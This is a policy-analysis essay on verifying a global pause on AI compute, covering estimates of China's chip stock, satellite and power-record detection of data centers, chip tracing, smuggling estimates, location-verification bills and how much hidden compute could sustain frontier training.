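ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips by how Chinese companies got them and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

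| How Chinese companies get the compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

A colleague separately estimated how much compute it takes to train and run China's models, and got almost the same total. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within a factor of ten.

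The rented chips are outside China, many of them in Southeast Asia, so other governments could switch them off without Beijing's consent. That leaves about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, well above the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI. Most of the difference is smuggled chips and chips made by smaller Chinese manufacturers, which Epoch AI doesn't count.

This weakens the argument that the rest of the world could achieve a 90 percent cut without China. If China had 1.8 million chips out of a world stock of 20 million, it would hold 9 percent. The cut would still be possible in theory, but the rest of the world would have to find and switch off nearly all of its own chips. The margin will be larger if the world's stock has grown faster than China's since those estimates.

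Public researchers have located only a small part of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Alibaba's Zhangbei site has about 130,000. Together the two sites hold roughly 12 percent of the 1.8 million. Epoch AI's evidence that Horinger is running includes an August 2026 satellite image that shows colored streaks on some of the cooling fans, a sign that they were turning.

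Chinese chips use a lot of power for the computing they do, which helps searchers. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. A cluster built with Huawei's chips therefore needs more than twice as much electricity and cooling for the same computing speed, which makes it easier to see. Foreign intelligence agencies probably also know about many more sites than Epoch AI does, as they apparently did with DeepSeek's Blackwell chips.

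### Looking for undeclared sites

Epoch AI's researchers mostly study data centers whose owners have announced them or applied for permits. Inspectors looking for hidden compute would have fewer leads and have to rely more on physical signs and informants.

Heat is the most useful physical sign of an AI data center. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents usually removes its heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Such a facility needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

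Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to get much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents because smaller data centers have less distinctive cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the equipment looks like what hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use, and at 100 it looks like ordinary air conditioning.

The evidence for this cutoff is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from one open analysis, which used a program by Joshua Clymer that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the program's true limit could be well under 10. Koopmanschap and Barten add that other researchers might detect smaller sites with more effort, and that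 intelligence agencies may have better methods than anyone has published.

There is also reason to think that 10 megawatts is too optimistic. A program that recognizes data centers in pictures still has to be given the right picture. Searching a whole country means checking a huge number of buildings, and a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce a thousand false alarms for every million buildings. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images much better for following construction than for finding data centers from scratch. Even Epoch AI, which usually starts from a tip, finds sites below 100 megawatts harder to discover.

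Electricity records can shorten the list of possible AI data centers. An AI data center draws a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use more at some hours than others. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady demand, and the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of the mines. But none of these looks much like an AI data center from above, so investigators can rule out far more buildings by combining power records with images than by using either alone. This works less well for data centers that draw about 1 megawatt, because many businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations use about as much. At 0.1 megawatts, the United States has millions of customers with similar demand.

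Other methods are more useful for confirming suspected sites. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need permission to fly over the site. Ground sensors can pick up vibration from cooling equipment if investigators can place them nearby. Thermal satellites can show whether a site is active at night. SatVu, a company that sells such images, told DataCentreNews UK that it can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters.

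Informants can reveal things that sensors can't detect, such as who owns the machines and what they are used for. A large data center needs builders, electricians, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might report it. A small site involves fewer people and produces fewer documents, so this method also works less well for smaller sites.

All of these methods work less well if the owner is hiding the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten are unsure whether facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could be found. They think one at the top of that range, which would hold a third of one percent of today's stock, would be difficult to conceal. They also suggest that at most roughly a million H100-equivalents could be hidden, since about that many chips have no known owner, but stress that all of this is very uncertain.

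Better chips will make the search harder, because the physical signs of a data center depend on its power use and not on its computing speed. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. If both trends continue, compute per megawatt at the largest sites will grow by about 40 percent a year. A 10-megawatt site built two years from now with the newest chips could do about twice as much computing as one built today.

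### What a government could add

Epoch AI has located 46 percent of compute, while 78 percent of chips have named corporate owners. Governments could close much of that gap by asking the owners, since a company like Google knows where its chips are. A law could require every company above the registration threshold to list its sites, with heavy penalties for leaving one out, and inspectors could visit a random sample to check. Most of the big owners are American, so the US government could obtain a large part of the list by itself, including many sites that American companies own abroad.

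Governments could also demand documents that public researchers see only in part or not at all. Epoch AI gets much of its information from permits that American local authorities publish, such as air quality permits for diesel generators. Many other places don't put such permits online, but their governments can read them. Governments could also order utilities to report every customer with a large, steady load, which would help most with sites between 10 and 100 megawatts. Tax and sales records would help identify the smaller owners in Epoch AI's mixed group, and manufacturers' shipment records would provide a separate check on the total.

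Cloud companies are another source of information. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. It recommends that the United States adopt a "Know Your Customer" rule, which would require cloud companies to identify their customers. The Biden administration proposed such a rule in January 2024. The rule would mainly reveal who was using chips that governments could already find, but it could still matter in a pause if governments exempted some users.

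With these powers, a 90 percent cut looks achievable if the United States, China and the main countries that host data centers all take part. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of chips. That may also be right, but public data can't confirm it, because the 3.36 million chips in the mixed group alone were about 17 percent of the stock.

A 99 percent cut would be much harder. Only about 300,000 H100-equivalents in a stock of 30 million could keep running, including those for hospitals and other exempt uses. ChinaTalk's central estimate for smuggled chips in China is 452,000. Governments would therefore have to find many chips whose buyers have already broken the law to get them, and they would need Beijing's help.

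## Tracing chips from factory to owner

Governments could start at the few factories that make AI chips and trace each chip to its current owner, rather than start by looking for buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying mainly on this method when rival states check on each other. Scher later co-wrote the draft treaty.

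Scher and Thiergart expect training to spread across many sites, which would make clusters of about 5,000 chips worth hiding. They think a state that had the chips could hide such clusters. Five thousand H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of existing data centers could supply that. A search for buildings would also send inspectors to many places with no AI chips. Ordinary computing used more than 80 percent of the world's data center power in 2024, and some of the data centers that do it run classified government networks. The chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data center construction, and think that might be enough for a government regulating its own companies.

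Future chips are much easier to trace than existing ones. Suppose a register opened today and recorded every new chip but no old ones. If the world's stock doubled every year, the register would cover half of all chips after one year and 90 percent after about three years and four months. If the stock grew by 50 percent each year, reaching 90 percent would take nearly six years. Until then, governments would also need to work out where the existing chips went.

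### From wafer to scrap

A chip passes through many hands, and most of them keep some record of it.

| Step | What happens | Main firms | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | A factory prints processors on a disc of silicon | TSMC, using machines from ASML | Wafers started and finished, by customer |
| Memory | Other factories stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks sold to each customer |
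| Advanced packaging | A plant joins processors and memory into one unit | TSMC | Finished units |
| Testing | Technicians reject units that don't work | KYEC, ASE | Passes and failures |
| Server assembly | A manufacturer mounts the chips in servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Supermicro, Dell | Serial numbers in each server |
| Shipment | Servers travel to the buyer, often through several sellers | Distributors, resellers, freight companies | Invoices and customs declarations |
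| Installation | The owner connects the servers | Cloud companies and other owners | Equipment lists |
| Resale | A new owner takes over | Brokers and resellers | Contracts, if anyone keeps them |
| Scrapping | The owner discards or destroys the chips | Owners and recyclers | Disposal certificates, if anyone asks for them |

Packaging is probably the best stage at which to count chips. By then each unit is recognizably an AI accelerator, and packaging adds the memory without which a processor can't do much frontier AI work. Koopmanschap and Barten find that TSMC has no competitor in this kind of packaging with a similar scale or success rate.

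Memory sales provide a separate check. According to IFP, an American think tank, Nvidia's H200 and its faster B200 use the same kind of memory stack, and making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. That matches the six stacks in each H200 and eight in each B200, since 600,000 stacks would be enough for either quantity. But the 75,000 B200s would provide about 1.7 times as much total computing speed as the 100,000 H200s, so inspectors would also need packaging records to know how much compute was built with the memory.

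Testing is a convenient point to cheat because a manufacturer could report a working chip as a failure and secretly sell it. Inspectors could prevent this by watching the destruction of rejected chips, much as the draft treaty would have them certify the destruction of broken ones.

Records become less reliable once chips leave the factory. Companies used to send employees to watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, but this is expensive and hard to do for millions of chips. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview from October 2026, the researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains that a chip may pass from its designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Reason's *Trump's Tracking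 of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, notes that American authorities have sometimes hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted.

A buyer's name can also be misleading at the first step, when a chip is ordered from the factory. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a piece of silicon made by TSMC, apparently on another customer's order. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American controls.

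### Balancing the books

With enough of these records, inspectors could rebuild the world's inventory by subtraction:

*chips unaccounted for = chips packaged − chips that failed testing − chips retired or destroyed − chips confirmed at known owners*

In one small example, the data center company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. Investigators can ask Megaspeed about the remaining 50,000 or so, though the gap alone doesn't show where those chips are or prove that anyone smuggled them.

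Epoch AI's figures allow a rough count of chips worldwide. The figures are based on sales, so they already exclude chips that failed testing, but they don't subtract chips that have been retired.

| | Millions |
|---|---|
| Chips produced | 20.2 |
| Traced to named companies | −15.7 |
| Attributed to China | −1.12 |
| Attributed to other owners | −3.36 |
| Remainder | About 0 |

Koopmanschap and Barten call these "chips", but the unit is probably H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI describes 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5 percent of its total.

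The remainder of zero doesn't rule out hidden chips, because Epoch AI counts any chips it couldn't assign elsewhere under "other owners". Any hidden chips are most likely in that category, though most of it is probably harmless. Epoch AI thinks the largest part belongs to neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI hardware. CoreWeave, the biggest, probably owned more compute at the end of 2025 than Elon Musk's xAI, which had about 660,000 H100-equivalents. If so, CoreWeave alone accounts for at least about a fifth of the 3.36 million. The rest includes other neoclouds, government-backed projects, businesses with their own servers, and national laboratories.

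Even the chips with a named owner don't meet the formula's definition of "confirmed at known owners". Nobody has counted most of them, and Epoch AI doesn't track which country they are in.

Small errors in this kind of accounting can hide a lot of hardware. Half a percent of the world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 100,000, the size of the largest secret facility that Koopmanschap and Barten say they can't rule out. One percent is about 200,000, as many as would still be running after a 99 percent cut. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the "other" category. Correcting the mistake removed about 1 million H100-equivalents from the world total, ten times as many as the secret facility would hold.

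Undercounting chips by 5 percent is tolerable if the goal is to cut computing by 90 percent, but not if the goal is to rule out a dangerous cluster. If inspectors overestimate production, they will look for chips that don't exist and may accuse a country of hiding them.

Governments could do much better than Epoch AI by obtaining serial numbers from manufacturers and matching them against the chips in each data center. A few percent of chips might still be missing, but governments would have a list of those specific chips, most with a last known buyer whom inspectors could question first.

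### How inspectors checked South Africa

Nuclear inspectors have rebuilt an inventory from production records before. South Africa enriched uranium for weapons at a pilot plant that it closed in 1990. It built six bombs, dismantled them in secret, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That autumn it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material.

The agency's inspectors could measure the uranium on the list, but they also had to judge whether South Africa had left anything out. They used years of the plant's operating records to calculate how much enriched uranium it should have made from the uranium that went in, then compared this with the declared stock and the waste. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons program, and the inspectors extended their work to the dismantled bombs. That September the agency reported that it had found no sign that the inventory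 was incomplete.

The inspectors arrived after production had ended and still reached a conclusion that other governments accepted, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to check an opening declaration of AI chips. Chips also have an advantage over uranium because they carry serial numbers.

In other ways South Africa was a much easier case. Its government had given up its weapons and wanted to prove it, so it let inspectors see old records and visit sites that weren't on the list. Its program was small, and the one main plant for weapons material had already shut. AI chips, by contrast, belong to thousands of owners in dozens of countries, and factories make millions more chips each year.

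The uranium check was also easier because uranium that enters a plant has to leave as product or waste, or stay inside. A silicon wafer limits how many processors can be cut from it, but the number that work depends on the factory's success rate, which a dishonest manufacturer could understate. Even so, the uranium check took nearly two years. If governments began a similar check on chips only after Buterin's pause had started, the pause might end before they had an answer.

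### How many chips smugglers have moved

American export controls have been an unintended test of chip tracing, and smugglers have moved a lot of restricted chips to China despite them.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024 (CNAS, 2025). They multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Journalists had found several dozen sellers, some with a few dozen chips and others with thousands, so the range of the 140,000 estimate was very wide.

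ChinaTalk extended this work to 2025, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added a second method. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
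| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI reached a higher figure mainly because it assumed that more of the smuggled chips were new and fast. Its second method starts outside China, with every case in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone missing or been diverted. These cases came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted that total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. This method gave about 530,000, and the gray-market method gave about 700,000.

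The estimate of total chip smuggling depends most on the share that investigators have detected. The true amount is 1.25 times the known amount if they have detected 80 percent of the smuggling, and ten times the known amount if they have detected 10 percent. Epoch AI's middle estimate of that share is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

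Two cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro, account for about 90 percent of the known total. In the second, a federal indictment accuses people at Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million worth reached China, though they suggest that the true share was over half. A plea deal in the case of another company, Hao Global, covers only 1,776 H100s. Most of the evidence is therefore still allegation, and a different outcome in one large case would change the totals considerably.

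The three estimates are also not fully independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for its gray-market half. Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these may be chips that prosecutors and journalists have already described, so the figure can't simply be added to the others.

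Smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s would make up about 3 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. The top of the range would be about 8 percent, which is most of the 10 percent that could keep running under a 90 percent cut. But smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from the country they end up in. Selling them is legal in China, and the Chinese government could probably find many of them by asking its own companies. Foreign inspectors would find the search much harder without its help.

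Smuggling cases also show how checks on buyers can fail. One broker ordered so many H100s (2,400) that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI includes the order in its list of smuggling cases, which excludes attempts known to have failed. In the Supermicro case, the front company had nowhere to put most of the servers it bought. Comparing each buyer's purchases with its data center capacity might have exposed this earlier.

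### Chips made in China

Chips that Chinese companies make for each other are the hardest to trace from the factory. Nvidia publishes its revenue, and TSMC's records cover nearly all of Nvidia's chips. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, discloses much less, and so does SMIC, which manufactures for it.

The high and low ends of ChinaTalk's range for Chinese-made chips differ by enough to fill five data centers of 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Much of the difficulty is in estimating how many processors work. Suppose SMIC starts enough wafers for a million processors. Huawei would get 300,000 if 30 percent work and 500,000 if 50 percent work, so an outsider who knew the exact number of wafers could still be wrong by 200,000.

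Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, because official Nvidia sales paused after the United States tightened its export controls. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's total production of AI compute to be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

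An error in estimating Huawei's output would therefore hardly affect a 90 percent cut, but it could easily hide one large cluster. If Nvidia produced 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, 4 percent of that would be 400,000. The memory shortage helps inspectors somewhat, since they could add China's memory purchases to its domestic memory production to get a ceiling on the number of accelerators. To get a more exact number, they would have to count finished chips inside Chinese factories.

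### Registers and location checks

No country appears to have a complete public or official register of AI chips. Several laws and tools cover parts of the job.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act (US) | Bill, expected in the annual defense package | Location of advanced chips that leave the US or change hands abroad |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (US) | Passed the Senate in May 2026 | Rewards for people who report smuggling |
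| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Announced in December 2025, for customers who want it | Performance and location of a customer's chips |
| EU data center reporting | In force since 2024 | Energy and water use of data centers above 500 kilowatts |
| Cluster reporting (US) | Revoked in January 2025 | Clusters above about 100,000 H100-equivalents |

The European rule covers sites as small as 500 kilowatts, which is enough to run only about 390 H100s. Owners don't have to report how many AI chips they have, and data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The rule could give inspectors a good list of European buildings to visit, but not a count of the chips inside. In the United States, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on large clusters in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal before the department made the rule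 final, and no federal replacement appears to have followed.

The Chip Security Act is the closest thing to a tracing law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to Legis1. The committee's March 2026 text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that leave the country or change hands abroad. The mechanism could be software, a physical device or regular visits to count the chips.

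Its prospects have improved. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defense package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach them, and that Congress has passed a defense package every year for more than half a century. The bills are not yet law.

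Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when it should call for random ones, since an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. The objection is sound, and it applies to any register that depends on inspections. A larger problem for a global pause is that the bill tracks only chips that go abroad, and a large share of the world's AI hardware is in the United States. Chips in the United States are easier to find by other means, but other countries would want proof that the US government had declared them all.

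The most discussed remote check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow the area. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

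IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges that software alone could do this fairly cheaply, and suggests combining it with a central register. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

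The most careful assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The paper compares methods including GPS, video inspections and sending chips in by mail, and concludes that only signal timing and physical inspection are accurate, secure, repeatable and easy enough to verify. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. CSET recommends signal timing as the main method, with inspectors following up on suspicious results, but warns that signal timing has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

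A chip that is never connected to the internet can't answer a location check. This matters especially for a pause, because a state with a secret cluster would certainly keep it offline. Inspectors would usefully learn that the chips were missing, but not where they had gone. Scher and Thiergart also worry that a skilled government could extract a chip's secret key and use it to answer from somewhere else. Location checks are therefore much better at catching smugglers, who need to sell chips to ordinary customers, than at finding a government's hidden compute.

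CSET wants one organization to be responsible for knowing where each exported chip should be, even after several resales. Its records would make up most of a register. If they also covered chips inside the United States, and Chinese factories kept equivalent records, governments would have the list they would need for a standby pause, at least for new hardware.

Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate, which would be checked before a chip could connect. This resembles Buterin's weekly signature, but an American regulator would presumably issue the licenses, which other governments might not accept. Under either scheme, accelerators already in use would lack the lock, so inspectors would still have to find them.

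## How much hidden compute would keep frontier training going

A half-percent error in a count of today's chips could leave about 150,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for. How much that matters to a pause depends on what a developer could do with them in one or two years.

### From chips to training runs

The computation in a training run is the product of four numbers:

*training FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization × time in seconds*

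Utilization is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 40 percent, 10,000 H100-equivalents running for a year yield:

10,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP

In the same time, a cluster of 100,000 yields 1.25 × 10²⁷ and one of a million yields 1.25 × 10²⁸. Developers who train with 8-bit numbers can get up to twice as much.

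The table shows how long each cluster would take to repeat the final training run of some well-known models.

| Model | Estimated training FLOP | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 12 days | 1 day | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 14 months | 6 weeks | 4 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years | 5 months | 2 weeks |
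| Largest models of mid-2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| Forecast for 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 160 years | 16 years | 19 months |

In one year, 10,000 H100-equivalents could supply more training compute than was used for any model released before February 2025. That month xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

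Most of these figures are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. The 2026 and 2028 figures come from a forum essay, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, which attributes the 2026 figure to "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model, and possibly to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The 2026 figure may be too low. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, came out in July 2025, and companies have released newer models since then. The trend points to a largest run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. If today's largest runs are twice as big as the essay estimates, a hidden project would need twice as many chips or twice as long to repeat one.

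Total FLOP is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Scher and colleagues counted DeepSeek-R1 as close to the frontier in 2025, although its training used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute.

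### What the final run leaves out

Developing a model takes more compute than its final training run. DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million for V3, which impressed Buterin, is the price of 2,788,000 chip-hours, or about 320 chips running for a year. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, pointed out in testimony to the House Science Committee that this covered only the successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it.

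Developers need those experiments to avoid wasting months on a bad design. Transformer quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as saying that a company wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it pays for a large run.

Reinforcement learning and synthetic data add to the compute that frontier training needs. Much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model on tasks repeatedly. IFP's *The H20 Problem* notes that this has made inference chips important for building frontier models, as well as for serving them to customers. An estimate of hidden compute would therefore be too low if it left out chips with slow connections on the grounds that they are poor at training.

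Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) has enough data for a rough estimate for Anthropic. The company had about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and more than a million a year later. If it averaged 500,000 at 40 percent utilization, it had about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP available in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that the versions of Claude sold by cloud companies used about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute and brought in 20 to 25 percent of its revenue from running models. If compute use is proportional to revenue, running models for customers took 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's compute, which leaves a little over 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for research and training. The final training run for Claude Opus 4 would be about a twentieth of that remainder. Even five runs of that size during the year would use only about a quarter of it.

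This estimate depends on several uncertain numbers, but the gap is wide enough that the main conclusion probably holds. A frontier company uses several times as much compute to work out what to train as it does on the training itself. A hidden project that copied known methods could skip much of that work. We assume below that a project uses half its compute on the final run if it only copies the frontier, and a quarter if it tries to pass it.

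Anthropic's history gives a rough idea of how much compute a frontier developer needs. A 99 percent cut in a stock of 20 million chips would leave 200,000. Anthropic had roughly that many for all its work, including serving customers, at the end of 2024, about five months before it released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI had about 1.74 million by the end of 2025, so a hidden project with 200,000 couldn't keep up with a company operating normally, but it wouldn't need to during a pause.

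### Borrowed weights, better methods and more time

A hidden project could start from an open-weight model and need compute only for further training. The draft treaty caps such training at 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H100-equivalents can do in about a month. How much compute a project saves by starting from a released model depends on how close that model is to the frontier. Starting this way also doesn't help much with going beyond the frontier, unless a modest amount of extra training can take an old model that far.

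The secret project could also use some of what other researchers discovered during the pause. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a member of the Plan A team, estimates that it could use 38 percent of the progress made elsewhere if companies had to publish all their training code and algorithms, 24 percent if only a select group of auditors saw them, and 7 percent under strict secrecy.

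These estimates assume that half of all progress comes from larger training runs, and a secret project can't copy that half without stealing the finished model. Plan A therefore steers companies toward more compute instead of better algorithms. Buterin's pause would have the opposite effect, because with most chips switched off, any progress would have to come mainly from better methods, which a hidden project could copy much more easily.

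A hidden project can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, up to a point. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But a project with two years available does better to wait for improvements and then train for a shorter time, because the methods it starts with will be out of date before a two-year run finishes.

The best length for that burst, in years, is one divided by the natural logarithm of the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a project facing a two-year pause would do best to wait 13 months and train for 11. The result would be as good as three years of training on the same chips with today's methods. If methods become ten times as efficient each year, the project would do best to wait 19 months and train for 5, which would match 16 years of training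 with today's methods. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could outdo the largest runs of mid-2026 before the pause ended.

The tenfold rate is better treated as a worst case than as a forecast, because a pause would slow research and small clusters may gain less from that research.

### Matching the frontier, passing it and running copies

To match the largest models of mid-2026 within two years, a hidden project would need about 104,000 H100-equivalents, assuming it used today's methods and half its compute went to the final run. Passing the frontier with a run five times larger, about one year's normal growth, would take 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for that run, and the project would also have to do more of its own research.

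| Aim, to be reached within two years | Methods stay the same | Threefold improvement a year | Tenfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 104,000 | 69,000 | 13,000 |
| Do the equivalent of a run five times larger | 1.04 million | 690,000 | 130,000 |

The numbers in the table are H100-equivalents under one project's control. A project that only wanted a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 would need fewer. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, it could repeat R1's final training run in 12 days.

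A project that only ran an existing model would not need to train one. A model performs about two operations for each parameter it uses to produce a token, which is a word or part of a word. If a model uses 50 billion parameters per token and writes 100 tokens a second, each copy needs 10¹³ FLOP/s. Chips running a model often achieve only a small part of their rated speed. At 10 percent of that speed, each H100-equivalent could run ten copies, so 10,000 copies would need 1,000 H100-equivalents.

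A larger model, or one that had to keep long documents in memory, might need ten times as many. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* instead assumed that simulating a human brain takes one petaFLOP a second, about the speed of one H100. Nobody knows the true figure, but on that assumption 10,000 human-level workers would need about 10,000 chips, the top of the same range.

This aim requires the least compute, and it may be the most dangerous in the emergency Buterin has in mind. If a model can already do AI research, thousands of copies could look for ways to train models with less compute. Someone replying in the same discussion warns that secret projects are "much more worrying" when an agreement starts deep into an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Hidden projects would have far less to work with if the pause began before anyone had a model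 that could do AI research.

### Plan A's secret project

The AI Futures Project has published the most developed model of a hidden project under an international agreement, as a supplement to Plan A. It assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States is equally competent at looking for them. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, China could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, with 80 percent confidence, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which doesn't account for inspectors finding the project later.

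That is a lot compared with the needs above, but the scenario takes place around 2029, in a world with many more chips. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives a figure from Plan A that equates 0.001 percent of world compute with about 2,800 H100-equivalents, so the total is about 280 million. The median of 1.5 million is about half a percent of this. The same share of today's stock would be 150,000, and the full range would be 30,000 to 420,000.

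Under the plan as Hamamoto explains it, companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would declare them first, and inspectors would account for every company with more than 2,800 within a year. About 1 percent of chip sales would not be traceable to a final location. Searchers would later find half of these chips in data centers identified from satellite images. For the remaining half a percent, both governments would offer money and amnesty to people who come forward. Scott Alexander's figure of 1.5 percent for China's hidden share, in *Introducing Plan A*, is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the group's range.

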